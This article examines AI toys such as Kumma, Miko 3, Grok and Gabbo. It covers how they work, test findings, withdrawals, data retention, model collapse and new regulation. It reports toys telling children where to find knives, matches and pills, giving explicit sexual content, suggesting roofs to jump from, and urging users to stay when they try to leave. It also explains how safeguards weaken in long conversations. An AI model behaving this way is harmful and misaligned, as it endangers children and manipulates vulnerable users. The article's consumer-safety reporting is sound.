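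Sellers mostly advertise AI toys as a friend or a teacher. The Miko 3 robot comes with a card addressed "Dear best buddy", and Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, introduces itself as "your best AI friend". Parents seem to prefer the teacher. In a poll cited in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), 70 per cent said it was extremely or very important that an AI toy help their child learn. Only 22 per cent wanted it to be a companion, and 56 per cent did not. Sellers often claim educational benefits without evidence, according to a March 2026 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

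AI toys are the best case for judging whether AI gadgets can be withdrawn, because researchers have tested several and companies, shops and legislators have all reacted.

### How a toy answers a child

The toy itself needs little more than a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. Most of the work happens on other companies' computers:

1. The toy records the child. Kumma records while the child holds down a button in its paw, and Miko 3 waits for the words "Hey Miko". Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to the AI model of the same name, records whenever it is on.
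2. The toy sends the recording over Wi-Fi, and a speech-recognition program turns it into text.
3. The toymaker's software adds instructions, such as the child's age and the character the toy should play, and sends everything to a general AI model.
4. The model writes a reply, which the toymaker may check with a filter.
5. Another program turns the reply into speech for the toy to play.

Mistakes can occur at any stage. Miko 3 sometimes misrecognized its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and described the game's dance moves to a user whose age was set to five.

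The toymaker's instructions can also lose their effect. OpenAI has said its safeguards may become less reliable in long conversations. One likely reason is that the model rereads the conversation before each reply, so the instructions become a smaller share of what it reads. Once the conversation reaches 6,000 words, 300 words of instructions make up less than 5 per cent of the total. Miko 3 largely avoids this problem because it retains almost nothing between questions. That makes it safer but a worse companion, since it can't recall a favourite colour that a child has just told it.

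### What the tests found

PIRG bought four toys for its November 2025 report but could fully test only three, because the fourth would not stay connected to the internet. Adult researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects, drugs, sex, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. Grok and Miko 3 usually changed the subject or suggested asking an adult, although Miko 3 said where to find matches. Kumma said where to find matches, knives and pills. In long conversations, it explained sexual fetishes in detail and brought up some that the researcher had not mentioned.

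Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions and note that a toy may answer the same question differently each time. The test therefore shows that Kumma could fail badly but not how often it did. But even rare failures would matter. If a toy gave one bad answer in 10,000 and a child had 100 exchanges with it every day, the child would hear three or four bad answers a year.

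When the researchers said they had to leave, Grok sometimes suggested doing something fun together instead. Miko 3 once replied, "I'll stay with you as long as you want me to." When a researcher wanted to play with friends, Miko 3 started a nursery rhyme video, though this may have been a misunderstanding. Parents could not rely on Miko's app to detect heavy use, because it reported 19 minutes in a week when the researchers had used the robot for more than an hour.

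Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3 and two soft toys, Grem and Bondu, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. In January 2026 it rated 27 per cent of the replies inappropriate for children. When a tester posing as an eight-year-old asked for more places to jump from, Miko 3 suggested a tree, a bench, a roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe.

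The testers asked some questions specifically to expose failures, so the 27 per cent does not measure how often a child would hear a bad reply. They also marked Bondu down for not knowing that neon is the most common element in the Milky Way with a two-digit atomic number, which is not something many six-year-olds would ask. Only 4 per cent of parents whose children use AI toys told the pollsters that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media argues from its own tests that the true rate is much higher, but its tests counted replies, not families. A better reason to doubt the 4 per cent is that a third of these parents did not know what their child's toy had said.

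Cambridge researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, then interviewed each child and a parent, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. When a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad," it misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested keeping the fun going. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present, then changed the subject.

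When a five-year-old said, "I love you," Gabbo asked the child to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". It looks like the child's words triggered a safeguard against romantic talk at the wrong moment. Stricter filters might have prevented Kumma's failures, but they would probably produce more replies like this one.

Some of the children hugged and kissed Gabbo. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said this might simply reflect their imaginations. Children also hug ordinary soft toys, and the study had no such toy for comparison. The study was deliberately small, and it could not show what happens after months of play because the children were using an AI toy for the first time.

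### Who checks the toymaker

The companies that supply the models leave most of the responsibility for safety to toymakers. OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT but lets other companies use its models in products for them. It told PIRG that these companies must keep minors safe, and that OpenAI provides tools to detect harmful content and monitors for violations.

PIRG examined the arrangement in a second report, in March 2026, by signing up as a developer with five AI companies. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. A developer could lie, but the answers would at least give the company a list of developers who admit to making products for children.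 The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

In *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa reports that PIRG also found more than 20 toys whose sellers said they ran on ChatGPT. Sellers of at least five others said they used Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use it in products for minors. These claims are weak evidence of which model a toy uses, since a famous name helps to sell it. But if the claims were false, parents would know even less about what their children were talking to.

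### The makers' case

Toymakers answer these criticisms by pointing to their safeguards. Curio told National Public Radio that it had designed its guardrails "meticulously", and it encourages parents to read their child's conversations in its app (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*). PIRG found the app's transcripts reasonably accurate. Miko said that face recognition on its robot is optional, that images never leave the device, and that parents can close a shutter over the camera.

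There is some evidence that AI can help children learn. PIRG cites a study in which a chatbot improved results in primary-school classes for English learners. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help develop communication skills. Common Sense Media found that some toys could make up stories around a child's name and interests, and that they handled simple requests adequately when they understood them.

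None of this shows that a particular toy teaches anything. The English lessons used a chatbot in a classroom, and the educators were describing their hopes. The benefit probably depends on how the maker designs the toy, as with the mathematics chatbots that gave pupils hints instead of answers. A company that advertises a toy as educational could test it against an ordinary picture book for a few months. Common Sense Media found no evidence that AI toys teach better than traditional toys or parents do.

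### How quickly a gadget can disappear

The Humane AI Pin is the clearest case of a complete withdrawal. On 18 February 2025 Humane announced that it was selling most of its assets to HP for $116 million and that the pins would lose their connection to Humane's servers ten days later. The pins could then no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions, though they could still report their battery level. Only recent buyers got refunds.

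FoloToy acted almost as fast, but for a different reason. Within days of PIRG's first report, FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales about a week later, after what it called a rigorous review. When PIRG tested seven toys a year later, Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

Software updates can repair an AI toy that is already in a child's bedroom. No one can repair an orange plate with uranium in its glaze this way, and it will be about as radioactive in a thousand years as it is now. A company can also withdraw a model within hours, while a plastic bag in the sea remains there after its manufacturer has closed.

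But a repair depends on whether the company is willing and able to make it. The maker of the Alilo bunny, a plastic toy marketed for children as young as three, promised a "rigorous and detailed" review after a bad result in December 2025. Daily Voice reports that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers again in 2026. The GoLabs AI Panda, another of the seven toys, gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives.

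Shops can also withdraw toys by refusing to sell them. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Walmart and Macy's had already made similar moves, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). By 2 December, Amazon was removing most of its listings, including toys from Miko, Curio and Alilo. eBay had yet to follow, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026). Amazon acted within nine days of the request, whereas the ban on selling microbeads in face scrubs came five years after the survey that prompted it.

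Delisting a toy does not affect those already sold. The campaigners also asked for refunds and warnings for existing owners. Some toys may return under other names, since many sellers are small. Fairplay, the children's advocacy group that organised the letter, said a few had already "slipped through the cracks".

An AI company also cannot always stop a toymaker from using its technology. In March 2026 FoloToy was advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, although OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. The advertising may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened an account under another name. It could also have been using an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run. No company can withdraw such a model once thousands of people have copies of the files.

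A company that can change a toy remotely can also make it worse. Pendley (2026) points out in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that a parent who reads a good review in November may own a toy that behaves differently by February. Unlike a test of a glazed plate, which is valid for decades, a test of a talking bear is reliable only until the next update. Regulators could require companies to repeat safety tests after major changes, much as carmakers must when they alter a design.

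### Recordings and attachments

Companies can keep a child's data after the toy stops working. According to PIRG, Curio says it deletes audio promptly but keeps transcripts for 90 days unless a parent removes them sooner. Miko's privacy policy allows it to store biometric data, such as information about a child's face, for up to three years. PIRG could not find a privacy policy for Kumma. If a company used a transcript to train an AI model, deleting the transcript does not remove its effect on the model.

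In January 2026 the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis found that anyone with a Google account could read more than 50,000 conversations between children and Bondu toys. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly and said it had found no sign that anyone else had accessed them. If someone had copied the conversations, Bondu could not have recovered them. Humane deleted its customers' data when it switched off its pins, so the main risk was that owners would lose notes and photographs they had not downloaded.

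A user's attachment to an AI gadget may be harder to end than a subscription. Late in 2024 the company Embodied ran out of money and warned that Moxie, its $799 robot for children aged five to ten, would probably stop working. Some parents posted videos of their children crying. Embodied wrote a letter to help parents explain the news, and later released software that let owners run the robot from a home computer. The videos don't show how long the children's distress lasted. It may have passed, as it does for most children who lose a teddy bear.

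Adults can resist a withdrawal themselves. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old one to paying customers within days. Some users described losing the model as they might describe losing a friend. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users' attachment delayed the change by about six months, far less than the decades governments have taken to restrict plastic packaging.

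In the trial described earlier, adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, which is some evidence that people can benefit from stopping. Researchers have not run a comparable trial with children who gave up a talking toy. The summer after a ban or delisting would be a good time to begin one, because many families would lose access for reasons unrelated to how their children are doing.

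### Waste and dependence

The electronic waste from AI gadgets is tiny by weight so far. A pair of Meta's glasses weighs about 50 grams, so the seven million pairs sold in 2025 will eventually become about 350 tonnes of waste. The Humane pins, at about 55 grams each with a spare battery, add roughly half a tonne. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022.

Measuring the waste by weight understates the problem a little, because small gadgets contain lithium batteries that can start fires in bin lorries and recycling plants. A toy also becomes waste sooner than it needs to if the servers it relies on close. An ordinary teddy bear can last for several childhoods, and even Kumma would still be a usable bear if its owner took out the speaker. A government could reduce this waste by requiring companies that shut down to release their software, as Embodied did.

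AI is harder to withdraw from institutions than from consumers. Few people depend on pendants yet, but the model that answers a child through a toy may also summarise a hospital's records or handle a shop's complaints. These organisations can often switch suppliers, just as Kumma's owners could choose between several companies' models in a web page's settings. Going back to doing the work without any AI is much harder, especially if the people who used to do it have left.

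This limits what we can learn from the Humane shutdown, which was easy partly because so few people depended on the pin. A gadget with ten million users, some of them blind people who rely on it to read signs, would be much harder to withdraw. Its maker could update every unit overnight and switch it off just as easily in technical terms, but the ways people used it would entrench it.

### Synthetic text and old steel

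Machine-written text may be the most durable thing AI leaves behind. Gadgets contribute little of it, because a toy speaks its replies aloud and most are never published. The text comes mainly from people who use the same models to write web pages, reviews and articles. Critics who compare AI to plastic have this kind of pollution in mind. It could lead to model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output get worse.

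A simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose one sentence in 100 of human writing contains a certain rare word. A model learns from 100 sentences and then uses the word exactly as often as it appeared in them. The next model learns from 100 sentences that the first one writes:

- Chance that a given sentence lacks the word: 0.99
- Chance that all 100 sentences lack it: 0.99^100 = about 37 per cent

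If all 100 sentences lack the word, the second model never learns it, so no later model in the chain can learn it either. The chance that the word has disappeared after ten rounds is more than 80 per cent. Real models learn from billions of sentences, so common words are safe. But an unusual fact or a minority dialect may appear only a few times even in a collection that large.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. They gave each model a passage about medieval church architecture to continue, and by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated much less.

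Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year that developers would have no reason to throw away all their human text. They compared what happens when each round's new text replaces the existing data and when it is added to that data. In a simplified mathematical case, if the data was replaced, the error after n rounds was n times the first model's. If the data accumulated, the error never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's, however many rounds there were. Each round still added mistakes, but they made up a smaller and smaller share of the data.

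In the rare-word example, the original 100 sentences would still be among the 1,100 present after ten rounds, so the word's share could fall from one in 100 to one in 1,100, but not to zero. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to preserve human writing, but it is weak evidence that AI output will ruin future models.

Some people compare text from before ChatGPT's release in 2022 to steel from before the first nuclear tests. Steelmaking uses a lot of air, and after 1945 the air contained traces of radioactive material that ended up in the metal. Physicists who needed very sensitive radiation detectors built them with older steel, some of it from German warships scuttled at Scapa Flow in Scotland in 1919. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website that lists collections of text and images made before generative AI became common. In 2024 Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq,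 a database of how often people use different words, partly because so much of the web was now machine-written.

The comparison suits researchers like Speer, who need to know that a person wrote the words, but it fits less well in other respects. Countries moved most nuclear tests underground after a 1963 treaty, and airborne radioactive material has declined so much that new steel is now clean enough for nearly all detectors. Machine-written text does not decay in this way. But researchers can copy old text as often as necessary, while a sunken battleship contains a limited amount of steel. People also continue to write, so new human text exists for anyone who can identify it.

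### Rules for AI toys

No major market yet requires a toymaker to prove before sale that years of conversation with its toy will not harm a child. Most existing rules cover the physical toy, the child's data or particular kinds of content.

In the United States an independent laboratory must test a children's toy for hazards such as lead and sharp edges before anyone can sell it. No federal rule requires a similar test of what the toy says. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect a young child's data, but Kumma began talking to PIRG's researchers without asking for that consent. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* says AI toys have "virtually no regulatory oversight", which is a fair description of the rules on conversation but exaggerates the lack of rules on batteries and paint.

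The FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. Two senators also asked toymakers what safeguards they had. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter in which campaigners urged the toymakers to publish their answers, including how they test for safety. Publication would be an easy way to find out whether the companies already know of problems, as DuPont did from its tests on rats.

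States have gone further. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in November 2026, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). The ban begins on 22 February 2027, after the Christmas season. California will ban sales for four years (KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*). Its ban starts on 1 January and covers toys for children under 16, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

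These bans treat carefully and carelessly designed toys alike, so toymakers have little reason to produce evidence of safety while the bans last, though researchers do gain time. Enforcement may depend on definitions. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) explains that whether New York's law covers a toy depends on whom the toy is for and what relationship its software is designed to sustain, so a bear that only plays a recorded story may be exempt. Many Amazon listings already advertised toys for three-year-olds while giving an official age of 16 to 18. A seller could try the same labeling to escape a ban.

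Both states also regulate chatbots that are not in toys. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. In October 2026, New York passed a law against certain unsafe chatbot features for minors.

In the United States, Amazon's new policy comes closer than these laws to requiring proof before sale. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that brands must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) compares this to the screening of fire extinguishers and life jackets. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a conversation is safe, as there is for whether a life jacket floats. Fairplay says it is unclear how Amazon will decide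 what to approve, and wants child development experts involved. AI companions marketed to adults remain on sale on Amazon.

The European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation is the most demanding rule for toys, but most of it does not apply until August 2030. It will require manufacturers to assess the risks of digital toys to children's mental health before selling them, and in many cases they will make the assessment themselves. The EU's AI Act already bans AI that exploits children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Parliament gives the example of a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour. The Miko 3 robot's advice to an apparent eight-year-old about roofs and windows comes close to this, although the Act is aimed at manipulation and the robot had probably just failed to detect the danger.

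China regulates the AI service that a toy uses. Rules on humanlike AI that took effect in July 2026 require companies to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and restrict emotional companionship for minors. Under earlier rules, a company must complete a security assessment and register a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This is a meaningful check before launch, though much of it concerns political content. Under the accompanying national standard, companies test samples of a model's replies against a pass mark of 90 per cent. The toys Common Sense Media tested gave unsuitable answers often enough to fail if the test used the same questions, but a toy that gave them one time in 20 could pass.
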